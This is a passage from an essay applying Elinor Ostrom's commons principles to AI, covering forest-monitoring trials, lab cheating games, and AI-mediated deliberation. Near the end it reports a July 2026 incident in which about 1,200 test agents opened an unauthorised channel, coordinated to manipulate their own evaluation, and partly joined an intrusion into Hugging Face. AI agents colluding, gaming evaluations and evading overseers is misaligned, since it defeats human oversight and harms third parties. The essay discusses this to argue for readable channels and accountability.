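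The size of that loss is uncertain. Forest beside two of the villages disappeared unusually fast, and the overall increase was much smaller without them. It was close to zero when the calculation also included private land around people's houses. Neighbouring villagers who were not in the trial may also have done some of the extra cutting. Still, judging a monitoring system only by the area it monitors can be misleading, since an AI with cameras along those paths could have reported fewer lost trees while the forest as a whole shrank.

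Eisenbarth and colleagues think that fear of punishment explains part of the shift away from the monitored paths. People who attended the meetings were more likely to expect their neighbours to notice rule-breaking, although people who already expected this may have been more likely to attend. Villagers did not reach a new agreement to cut less. No village changed its official rules, and the share of households that considered it acceptable to break them fell by only about 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

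This result does not refute Ostrom's account of monitoring, in which people watch one another keep an agreement they helped to make. In Uganda, the forest users' organisations had negotiated the rules with the National Forest Authority, which also imposed most of the formal penalties. The research project paid the new monitors, whom village leaders had helped to recruit. These monitors were less answerable to the users than the guards at Jylachitti, whose wages came from the households they protected. A year may also be too short for norms to change.

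Still, more information did not lead villagers to change their rules. Most households in the monitored villages received news about the forest, and most agreed they would not have had it otherwise. An AI could supply more accurate measurements at lower cost, but a lack of information was apparently not the main thing keeping villagers from limiting their use of the forest.

### Who can remove a bad leader

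In Ethiopia, Kahsay and colleagues ran a trial comparing monitoring by members of forest user groups with monitoring by the government. It covered all 132 groups in the districts of Adaba and Dodola. Each group has up to 30 households, which have exclusive rights to a block of forest and earn on average a quarter of their income from it. Prominent local people usually run the groups, and almost 70 percent of groups had no committee to check on these leaders.

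The researchers randomly assigned the groups to four arrangements. In the first, members elected a monitoring committee, which inspected the forest and the accounts and reported to a general meeting. Members then voted anonymously on whether to praise, reprimand or dismiss their leader. In the second, the regional forest agency carried out a similar inspection and could dismiss the leader, in which case members elected a new one. In the third, the agency inspected the groups and gave solar panels to the three best leaders. The remaining groups continued as before.

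| Arrangement | Groups | Leaders replaced | Days the leader patrolled | Days an ordinary member patrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added monitoring | 34 | 1 | 54 | 48 |
| Members monitor and can dismiss | 33 | 6 | 52 | 55 |
| Agency monitors and can dismiss | 33 | 9 | 71 | 66 |
| Agency monitors and rewards | 32 | 2 | 60 | 61 |

About two and a half years after the trial began, forest experts counted young, healthy trees of the kind villagers cut for fuel, building and sale. Groups whose leaders the agency could dismiss had about 17 more of these trees per hectare, or 53 percent more, than groups without added monitoring. The estimates for the other two arrangements were also positive but not statistically significant. With only about 30 groups in each arrangement, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from monitoring by members.

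Differences in patrolling may explain why the agency had more effect. When members did the monitoring, they patrolled more but their leaders did not. When leaders risked dismissal by the agency, they spent more time in the forest and the members followed. Kahsay and colleagues suggest that ordinary members may hesitate to punish a powerful neighbour caught stealing timber. Even if votes are anonymous, people in a group of 30 households may easily work out who made a complaint.

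Monitors who answered to the users had one of the best records in the 77 cases studied, but in the Ethiopian trial the clearest gains came from monitors who answered to the government. The most likely reason is that the cases and the trial involved different kinds of groups. Members who build their own monitoring system may already be strong enough to challenge their leaders, whereas the trial gave the same system to groups chosen at random. Kahsay and colleagues warn that their results do not measure the value of monitoring that successful groups develop for themselves.

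A further analysis supports this explanation. The agency's monitoring helped mainly in groups that had earned little from their forest before the trial. It made no meaningful difference in groups that had earned more, apparently because their own institutions already worked. Outside monitoring was most useful when added to weak self-government, and the groups kept their rights to the forest and the power to choose the next leader.

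### What outsiders can introduce

The six-country trials show that outsiders can introduce monitoring and that it has a small benefit on average. The other principles have not had comparable tests. Recognition has to come from outside, because a group cannot grant itself legal rights. Outsiders can also help set boundaries. The Ethiopian government and a German development agency marked out the forest blocks, while village residents voted on who could join. Oldekop and colleagues reported in 2019 that Nepal's transfer of forests to local groups had reduced deforestation and poverty. But *A global analysis of the social and environmental outcomes of community forests*, which covers 643 cases in 51 countries, found that few community forests improved the environment, incomes and people's rights to the forest at the same time.

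Some experimental evidence also suggests that outsiders can teach people to design better penalties. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, university students competed for scarce resources in a simulated foraging task, and some groups received guidance based on Ostrom's principles. The guidance helped inexperienced groups create wiser systems of enforcement. An AI could easily give such advice. But students in a simulation do not have to fine their relatives, and the three communities in Maharashtra already had suitable penalties on paper but had difficulty applying them.

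A broader programme may not solve the problem. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) describes a randomised trial in Namibia, where communities received four years of support for managing shared grazing land and cattle. Eight of thirteen measures of social relations and behaviour showed large, lasting improvements. Yet land condition, cattle productivity and household finances stayed the same or got worse, possibly because the communities could not control grazing. The programme was a substantial success if judged by its support for self-government, but herders whose pasture continued to decline might reasonably disagree.

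The evidence for rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to contributions comes from groups that developed those rules over time. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, irrigation communities normally divide water according to how much land each member owns, which also determines how much maintenance the member owes. In a drought, they change the rule so that everyone has enough to survive. An AI could work out a similar schedule for another valley in seconds, but the case studies cannot show whether farmers there would accept it as fair, or follow it in the first dry year, if they had not developed it themselves over time.

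Outsiders can also create institutions that only appear to give members collective choice. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, residents belonged to an assembly that was supposed to make decisions about their grazing land, but it did not work as a decision-making body, and management of the land failed. A village like this would pass if the only test were whether members had a forum.

This gap in the evidence matters most for an AI meant to support self-government, because such an AI would mainly protect people's power to change the rules. None of the trial results above comes from giving randomly chosen groups more of that power. The closest test is the Ethiopian arrangement in which members could vote out their leader, and it produced no clear improvement in the forest. People may still value self-government for its own sake. But the claim that an AI will lead to better-managed forests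 and canals by giving people more say over their rules is based on case studies, in which the groups with more say may have been the ones that already cooperated.

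## Deciding who belongs and helping members make their own rules

Elinor Ostrom's first three principles are that boundaries are clear, rules fit local conditions, and most people affected by the rules can help change them. To turn these principles into requirements for an AI, a designer has to decide what the AI should do and refuse to do under each one, and how members would notice if it went wrong.

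### Who counts as a member

Suppose a canal serves 60 landowners and 40 tenants, who disagree about whether to shorten the water slots.

| | For shorter slots | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 36 | 24 |
| Tenants | 8 | 32 |
| Everyone | 44 | 56 |

The proposal passes if only landowners vote and fails if tenants vote too. An AI that chose which of these groups to serve would decide the outcome before anyone voted. Voting on who may vote doesn't solve the problem, because the landowners alone might exclude the tenants, while all 100 people might include them.

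Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, suggest that a system should answer to everyone it affects, which means all of humanity for some systems and fewer people for others, such as a local government. This rule would include the tenants and a village downstream. But someone has to work out whom the canal affects. If the AI does it, the AI is again choosing its own principals, the people whose instructions it follows. A small change in how much lost water counts as an effect could include or exclude a whole village. The rule may also include too many people. A bad harvest affects the merchant who buys the grain, but few irrigators would give him a vote on the gates.

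It would be safer for the AI to ask separately who is a member and who is affected. It would start with the members whom the association's rules and the law already recognise, and keep a public register of them. Outsiders who expected a decision to affect them could add themselves to a second list without waiting for the AI to identify them. They would receive notice of proposals, the same forecasts as members and a chance to speak. Only the members, or a court or wider body with authority over the members, could give these outsiders a vote.

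Hearings like these can change a decision, but they are slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American patients, doctors and advocates helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys, after objections that the old rules were unfair to some groups. The process took 20 years. An AI could speed up a hearing by translating and sorting what people say.

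The AI would refuse to add or remove members on its own initiative. It would also refuse orders to do so from the chairman or its supplier, unless the association had approved the change through its own procedure. This arrangement's weakness is that it favours people who already have rights. Alicante's land requirement kept most of its farmers out of the assembly, and an AI there would have started from a register that left them out. It could have carried their petition to the assembly and told them which court might hear it, but it would not have given them the vote.

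Members could suspect a problem if people who clear the silt or pay the fees were missing from the register, or if the same outsiders kept learning of decisions too late to object. The clearest sign would be the AI taking instructions from someone the association did not recognise.

### Learning rules that nobody wrote down

To fit in at a canal, an AI has to learn the farmers' working rules, but it also brings assumptions from its training. AI Frontiers reproduces a chart comparing how GPT models and people in different countries answered questions about values. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the answers matched. The chart covers older models, and newer ones may do better. Tessler and colleagues write that language models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't naturally use standard English. An AI might therefore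 have the most trouble understanding a farmer at the tail end of the canal who speaks a local dialect.

To reduce this risk, the AI would interview farmers at the head and tail of the canal separately and compare their accounts with what happens at the gates. It would record who described each rule, who disputed it and when someone last followed it. If two accounts conflicted, it would keep both. If nobody could describe a rule for some situation, it would leave a gap instead of filling it with what irrigation associations usually do.

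Recording a custom can make it less flexible, even if the record is accurate. Farmers may let a sick neighbour water early because nobody has to defend the exception as a rule. Once it is written down, someone may demand the same treatment or ask the meeting to abolish the exception. Members should therefore be able to keep a custom out of the record.

People also rarely correct records that others keep about them. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where AI agents interview users to learn their views and then give opinions for them. Users could edit any opinion, and a weekly email asked them to review something their agent had done. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. Some may have been satisfied, but an AI on a canal should not take silence as agreement. Its entries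 could lapse at the end of each season unless members confirmed them, and it would never deny anyone water because of a rule it had only inferred.

When members do write their rules down, they could check how the AI applied them. Tang's *Communal AI for a Plural World* describes an OpenAI model small enough to run on a laptop. It reads a community's own policy, checks the output of other AI systems against that policy and shows its reasoning. Farmers could then see which clause the AI had relied on and tell it if that clause no longer applied.

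One warning sign would be farmers on neighbouring canals starting to adopt the same rules despite having different soil and water. Another would be farmers starting to ask the AI what their own customs are. Members could also have the AI predict how the water guard would handle the next ten disputes, then check whether its predictions were wrong more often for farmers at the tail end of the canal.

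### Secretary, mediator or delegate

An AI could help people change their rules in three roles. As a secretary, it would take notes, translate, draft members' proposals and forecast their effects. As a mediator, it would write its own proposals, meant to win agreement. As a delegate, it would speak for an absent member.

Whatever its role, the AI would forecast the effects of every proposal, and of keeping the present rule, in the same form and state its uncertainty. It would refuse to set the agenda, break ties or treat its prediction of a vote as a vote. Members should worry if most new rules began as the AI's ideas, if they could not explain a rule they had voted for, or if no proposal ever passed against the AI's advice.

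An AI that helps members draft rules can easily end up deciding for them. If a farmer asks for "a fairer schedule" and receives a finished one, the AI has decided what is fair. It could instead offer one draft that gives every farm equal time, another that gives equal water per hectare, and a third that rewards work on the canal. The farmer would choose among them or reject them all, and the proposal would go to the meeting under his name.

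### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on AI mediation, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, and reported it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

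Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these themselves and criticised the winner in private, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another.

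In 75 groups, the researchers also chose one person at random to act as mediator, and offered that person a bonus for each statement of theirs that the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI would do better than an experienced mediator.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change in other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so private mediation may matter more than whether the mediator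 is an AI.

The system took minority opinions into account. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and an analysis of the texts found that their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent after the criticisms. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so dissenters could gain influence over the wording even as they lost supporters in the group.

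Members could also exploit the extra weight given to criticism. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the system assumes people are sincere and that repeated use may teach some to manipulate it. For example, a farmer who deals with the same AI every season could learn that exaggerated objections work.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* relays Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. This matters on a canal, where neighbours have to repair the same bank even if they have never argued face to face.

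Agreement can also be too vague to use. Every farmer might agree that "water should be shared fairly" without settling who gets less in a drought. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The judges gave the most representative method 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for whether someone could act on the result. They gave a single model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the participants less well. The test covered only ten discussions and no humans judged the results, but any group turning a shared principle into a schedule faces the same tension.

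### Facilitators that leave the answer to the group

An AI can also improve a discussion without writing the conclusion. Of the farmers sharing a canal, one may know about a leak and another about a neighbour's plan to plant rice. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people combine such scattered knowledge. In the study, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew.

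The AI had no access to the candidates' ratings. It followed the chat and, when it judged that a message would help, summarised the discussion, encouraged a quiet member to speak or argued for an option the group was neglecting. Without AI, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 percent). They did so in 26 of 46 groups (57 percent) when the AI wrote to everyone, and in another 26 of 46 when it wrote to members privately. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from persuading the last person to agree with the others rather than from sharing more information.

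Unlike a dispute over fair shares, that task had a correct answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a question of values by asking groups of three to divide real money among charities. In the larger of its two experiments, 225 groups held discussions with two kinds of AI facilitator and with none. The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but participants preferred having them.

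The facilitators also affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less when the AI mainly summarised, and 5.5 points less when it looked for problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons. Parisi and colleagues think the AI drew attention to unusual suggestions by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory, and most charities saw smaller changes. Still, an AI that mainly summarises can influence a decision, since a shift of 3 points would turn a 52 percent majority into a minority.

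Asking members whether the process felt fair would not have revealed this. Many participants said the AI helped include everyone, but the differences in how often people spoke did not shrink, and the group's own messages fell from about 15 to 14 per discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), participants similarly rated AI facilitators as better at drawing people out and summarising, but otherwise reported much the same experience of the task.

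*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues showing that AI summaries also underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives people's comments. An AI secretary could summarise a meeting several times with the comments in different orders and report where the versions differed. It could also link each point to the speaker's own words, so that a farmer could check how the summary presented his objection.

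An AI facilitator may help more if it says less. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared a facilitator that followed an expert's script with one that had learned when to speak. The learned version spoke about four times per discussion instead of five, and participants described it as more patient and neutral. However, only about 3 percent more participants had no complaints with the learned version than with the scripted one.

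Helping a weaker member can backfire. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in South Korea with 96 people in groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, the AI reworded the junior's private objections and mixed them with its own arguments to hide their source. This increased participation but made juniors feel less safe and less satisfied. The seniors dismissed the messages as coming from a machine, and the juniors saw their views ignored. Groups had a better atmosphere when the AI presented only its own counterarguments.

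An AI that passes on tail farmers' complaints anonymously could have the same problem. It should at least tell the meeting that a complaint comes from a member, and let the farmer have a trusted neighbour present it instead.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

Taiwan's 2024 assembly went further than these experiments because its proposals led to legislation. According to Tang, who helped organise it, participants talked in small groups for about an hour before language models combined their ideas. One group wanted platforms to label every advertisement as a probable scam until someone signed for it digitally. Another proposed slowing connections to the videos of any foreign company that ignored the rules. Experts answered questions about whether the ideas would work, and the participants then voted. Tang says even those who did not support the final package could live with it.

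The AI recorded the groups' proposals and also mediated between them, since it chose how to combine them. The organisers sent invitations at random and matched the participants to the population, but people still had to volunteer. Those who did may have been more interested in the issue of fraud or more trusting of the government than other people, and matching by age or occupation would not correct for this.

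Anyone can check that the legislature passed new laws in 2024, but the claim that the advertisements had almost vanished by 2025 rests on Tang's account. An independent test would compare how many scam advertisements ran and how much victims lost before and after the laws, using figures from neither the organisers nor the platforms. Even a confirmed fall would mainly be evidence that the laws worked. Crediting the assembly would also require showing that the legislature would not have acted without it. Tang explains that no politician wanted to look "pro-fraud", but that would have been equally true without the assembly.

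Tang also says that more than 100 collaborative meetings helped raise trust in Taiwan's presidency from 9 percent in 2014 to over 70 percent in 2020. Those years included a change of president and a widely praised early response to COVID-19, so the figures don't measure how much the meetings contributed.

### Sending an AI to the meeting

A delegate could help a farmer who works at night or cannot leave a sick child. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people in the United States to divide a budget among priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three arrangements. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an AI interviewed them and then took their place in such a discussion. In the third, an AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

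Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking in person, 6.9 for sending a delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated the delegate process about as fair as speaking for themselves. But nobody in the experiment talked with other humans. When the researchers asked participants to compare a delegate with a discussion among humans, they were evenly split.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that a delegate had more influence if its user told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its demands in numbers. Speaking later and running on Claude Opus 5 also helped. Farmers who knew this or could afford a better model would therefore get more of what they wanted, whatever the merits of their case. An association could limit the length of messages and require everyone to use the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, but have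 not tested them.

Delegates may also agree too easily. When the researchers first had AI agents write policies in 1,000 simulated discussions, every discussion ended in agreement at the earliest opportunity. The researchers had to switch to budgets to create real conflict. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) likewise concludes that such agents are poor guides to how much a human group would agree.

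On the Habermolt website, opinions that agents wrote from stored profiles had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the closest possible match. Opinions written after an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from profiles began with the same phrase. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. If agents like these met as farmers' delegates to plan for a drought, they might announce a consensus that the farmers did not share.

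For most associations, the secretary is the best role to start with, because members who heard the discussion can catch the secretary's mistakes. A mediator is worth trying when a meeting is stuck, provided that members can see the drafts it rejected and still vote on the result. A delegate is best kept for someone whose views would otherwise go unheard. It should interview her about the question and present her view, but leave the vote to her.

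### Whether people lose the ability to deliberate

Tang aims the comparison with sending robots to the gym especially at delegates. The worry is plausible, since running a meeting takes practice. But the experiments above lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show whether an association that used AI for five years could still manage without it.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 points after a delegate spoke for them. The small difference suggests that people still learn something from a discussion they do not join, but it does not show whether they can still bargain with a neighbour or accept a defeat. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated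 it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI could therefore give members less practice by discouraging some of them from taking part.

AI can also give people more practice at making rules. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) had 44 university students draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring. The system used interviews with 90 people to predict how many of them would support each draft. Some students could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their views. These students reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more points of view. A farmer could rehearse a proposal in the same way before taking it to a meeting. But the students practised for less than an hour, and the interviewees could not respond to them, so the skill may not carry over to a real dispute.

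Members could also keep meeting but let the AI shape what they think. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Such an AI may also be able to persuade members to accept a particular water schedule. The Habermas Machine study found no evidence that slanted statements caused the changes in people's opinions, but the charity experiment found that facilitators shifted some allocations. These results suggest that an AI can shift a group by a few points without anyone intending it, but not that current facilitators control what groups decide.

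A difference of a few points could still matter if one model served hundreds of canals and shifted decisions in the same direction on all of them. No single association would notice, so someone would have to compare decisions across many associations, with and without the AI.

To protect their skills, members could take turns as secretary and hold at least one meeting each season without the AI. These meetings would probably be slower and might produce worse rules. But if fewer people came, only the usual speakers made proposals, or nobody could explain the accounts, members would know, while they could still do something about it, that they had come to depend on the AI.

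## Monitoring, sanctions and disputes when an AI takes part

Farmers who have agreed on a water schedule can still gain by breaking it. Under Ostrom's fourth, fifth and sixth principles, which address this temptation, monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and rise with repeated violations, and members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. An AI could make monitoring much cheaper, which would change how heavy the penalties need to be and give new power to whoever runs the AI.

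### What a cheat gains

Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker studied the temptation to overuse a shared resource in a laboratory game for eight players. In each round, players divide their tokens between a safe market and a shared pool. A token in the safe market always earns 5 cents. A token in the pool earns 23 − 0.25X cents, where X is the total number of tokens in the pool. Each added token therefore lowers the return on every token in the pool, just as each extra hour of pumping from a shared aquifer lowers everyone's yield. *Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments with Adaptive Agents Employing Alternate Communication Routines* (Deadman, Schlager and Gimblett, 2000) later used the same figures for simulated players.

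Compared with the safe market, the pool gives a player who puts in x tokens a gain of x(18 − 0.25X), where X is the total from all eight players. The group's gain is X(18 − 0.25X), which peaks at 324 cents when X is 36, or 4.5 tokens each. But a selfish player counts only her own gain. If the other seven put in a total of Y tokens, her best reply is 36 − 0.5Y. When all eight make their best reply, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gains only 128 cents, about 40 percent of the best result.

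Suppose the players agree to put in 4.5 tokens each and one of them cheats. The others put in 31.5 in total, so the cheat earns the most by putting in 20.25.

| | Total in the pool | Gain per player (cents) | Group's gain (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the agreement | 36 | 40.5 | 324 |
| One player cheats | 51.75 | 102.5 for the cheat, 22.8 for each of the others | 262 |
| Everyone is selfish | 64 | 16 | 128 |

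The cheat gains an extra 62 cents, and the other seven players lose 124 cents between them. To deter a purely selfish player, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine must exceed 62 cents. If the group detects 25 percent of cheating, the fine must be more than 248 cents, which is over six times what an honest player gains in a round. If it detects 80 percent, a fine of about 78 cents is enough. Monitoring that catches most cheating therefore allows smaller fines. It also gives power to the monitor's operator, who can overlook a friend's cheating, look harder for a rival's or threaten to report someone.

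The fines at Castellón were only a few pennies, much less than this calculation requires, perhaps because the same farmers meet again. If cheating destroys the agreement, the cheat gets 16 cents instead of 40.5 in every later round, and over three such rounds the loss exceeds the original 62. A farmer who expects to share the canal for decades may need little further deterrence, as long as the neighbours would notice a theft. But a collapse also hurts the honest farmers, and a small fine lets them respond to a theft without giving up the agreement.

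### Talk works better than punishment alone

Players who could not communicate did about as badly as the theory predicts, or worse. Ostrom (2005) reports that groups earned 37 percent of the possible gain when each player had 10 tokens a round. When each had 25, they earned −3 percent, slightly less than if they had put nothing in the pool. Many players put in more tokens when the pool had just paid over 5 cents a token and fewer when it had paid under 5, so use of the pool kept rising and falling.

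In another version, players left their terminals after the tenth round and sat in a circle to talk before each further decision. Their agreements were not binding, and they saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had broken one. Yet groups with 10 tokens per player earned close to 100 percent of the possible gain, and groups with 25 earned 62 percent. Players put in more than they had agreed in 5 percent of decisions in the 10-token game and 13 percent in the 25-token game. Agreements may have held better in the 10-token game because each player had fewer tokens to put in, so one cheat did less harm. When the total came out too high, groups scolded the unknown culprit, who usually went back to the agreed amount.

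This result should make a designer hesitate before installing a sensor on every gate. Strangers kept an agreement when they could see only the total, and in the smaller game they kept it almost perfectly. But they needed to keep talking. EconPort's *Investment Game* describes a similar experiment in which the benefit of a single conversation faded after a couple of rounds.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner compared talk alone, punishment alone, and one conversation followed by chances to punish. Players could pay a fee to fine others. Standard theory predicts that nobody will do this, but people did, and the fines reduced overuse of the shared resource. However, the fees and fines together cost more than the group gained from better cooperation. Punishment became worthwhile only when players could talk and decide for themselves whether to have fines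 and how large to make them.

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen et al., 2010) summarises those findings and tests them in a more lifelike game. Groups of five moved figures around a computer screen to collect tokens, which grew back faster where some tokens remained nearby. In some periods, players could send one another text messages beforehand. In some, they could punish another player by giving up one of their own tokens to take two away from that player. A patient group could collect about 665 tokens in a four-minute period, but groups that could neither talk nor punish cleared the screen of tokens in about 90 seconds.

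Across 33 groups, letting players talk raised the harvest by about 92 tokens per period, from a base of about 298. Punishment alone added about 4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Players who lost tokens without explanation could not tell whether the complaint was about speed, location or the amount taken, and carried on as before. When players could talk, those who were punished slowed down. Some punished players retaliated instead, 13 percent in groups that could not talk and 9 percent in groups that could. In the groups that could not talk, fear of retaliation was an important reason for not punishing anyone.

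Groups that had only talked continued to do well after the messages stopped, but groups that had both talked and punished did not. Janssen and colleagues suspect that using punishment weakened the agreement. But groups whose agreements were already weak may have punished more, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

An AI that enforces water rules on a canal needs to give a reason for each penalty. An automatic deduction from a farmer's water account would resemble the unexplained loss of tokens. A message that gives the reading, the rule and a way to reply would be closer to the version that worked.

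### When fines reduce goodwill

Even a clear threat can make people less cooperative. Ostrom describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which an investor sent money to a stranger, the experimenters tripled it, and the stranger decided how much to return. Without fines, 79 percent of the strangers returned something, compared with only 42 percent when investors could threaten to fine anyone who returned less than they demanded. Returns were highest when an investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Fehr and Rockenbach think people saw that restraint as fair, and saw a threat attached to a greedy demand as hostile.

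Fines imposed from outside can also lose their effect. In another experiment that EconPort describes, players chose how much time to spend collecting firewood. They averaged about 4.3 units, although 1 would have been best for the group. A weakly enforced quota cut the average below 2 in the first round, but it climbed back above 4 after players learned that the penalty was mild and others were ignoring the quota.

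Better detection by an AI would probably have slowed the decline, but the players would still have been under a quota they had not chosen. The Castellón farmers also faced mild fines, but they had their own rules, guards who answered to them and neighbours they would see again. An AI can supply detection but not these other conditions. It should therefore administer only penalties that the members have adopted, and its first response to a breach should carry no fine. The evidence for starting without a fine comes from anonymous strangers who played once, so an association should treat it as a sensible starting point and change it if theft rises.

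### An AI that hands out the resource

A more ambitious design would let an AI control the resource itself. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of four people recruited online. A manager divided a pool of up to 200 units among the players each round. Players could keep what they received or return some of it, and returned units grew by 40 percent before going back into the pool. If players kept too much, the pool ran out and the game ended.

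Simple sharing rules did badly. When the manager gave everyone an equal share, people could benefit from others' contributions without making their own, and only 5 percent of games lasted all 40 rounds. When it gave shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60 percent of games lasted, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next and so had nothing to return from then on.

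The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find a manager that maximised the imitation players' earnings. With real people, 65 percent of its games lasted to the end, and 55 percent of those still had all four players. Players earned about 150 percent more than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. When a player returned too little, the AI usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. It was stricter when the pool was low. It learned to use these brief, reversible penalties without being programmed with Ostrom's principles.

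Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the AI. The manager splits a share (R/200)^22 of the pool equally among players and divides the rest in proportion to what they last returned, where R is the amount in the pool. About 10 percent is split equally when the pool is 90 percent full, and about 80 percent when it is 99 percent full. This rule did as well as the original AI. Under a retrained AI, players later earned somewhat more, but their earnings were less equal. Players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

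Players may have preferred the simple rule partly because the researchers explained how it worked. They told players under the AI only that its goal was to make everyone as much money as possible. Either way, an association could use AI to search for a good rule and then adopt a version that members can read, apply and amend without the AI. Koster and colleagues likewise hope that machine learning will inform human policymakers rather than replace them.

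As a manager, however, their AI is a small example of the aggregating target. The researchers chose its objective, total earnings, and players could not question that objective or vote the manager out. Players also could not talk to each other, so the experiment does not show whether a learned manager does better than people who organise themselves. In the token game, groups with 10 tokens per player came close to the maximum just by talking, and groups with 25 reached 62 percent of the maximum, but the two games differ too much to compare directly.

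Repeating this on a canal would also be difficult in practice, because the imitation players learned from hundreds of games, whereas a canal with 60 farmers produces one season of data a year. Canals also connect their users unevenly, since the water one farmer lets pass becomes the next farmer's supply. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a related problem, in which every participant is also a local pool linked to neighbouring ones, and treats as an open question whether an adaptive manager can sustain cooperation there.

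### When the users are AI agents

Farmers may also send AI agents to trade water or operate gates for them. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery and discuss its use. Most of the models soon exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the experiment showed that a helpful assistant does not automatically use a shared resource with care.

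More recent work has moved from testing models to designing rules for groups of them. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues that agents can each be well aligned and still exhaust something they share, such as computing power or a public database. Sixty agents could each serve their own farmer perfectly and together drain the canal the farmers share. The paper also argues that people should have a say in the values built into agents' institutions for as long as people bear the consequences.

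Ostrom's principles may not transfer unchanged to groups that include AI agents. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that an owner can copy, replace or rename an agent, so a bad reputation or a ban may have little effect. He proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent. An association should therefore fine the farmer whose agent took the water, and count the agent's earlier breaches against that farmer even after a change of software.

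Communication among agents can be dangerous too. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to test in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents used communication to work around their overseers, whereas human players in the laboratory had used it to protect a shared pool from cheats. Farmers' agents should negotiate over a channel that members can read, and the AI that monitors the gates should not take part in the bargaining.

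### Who sees the readings

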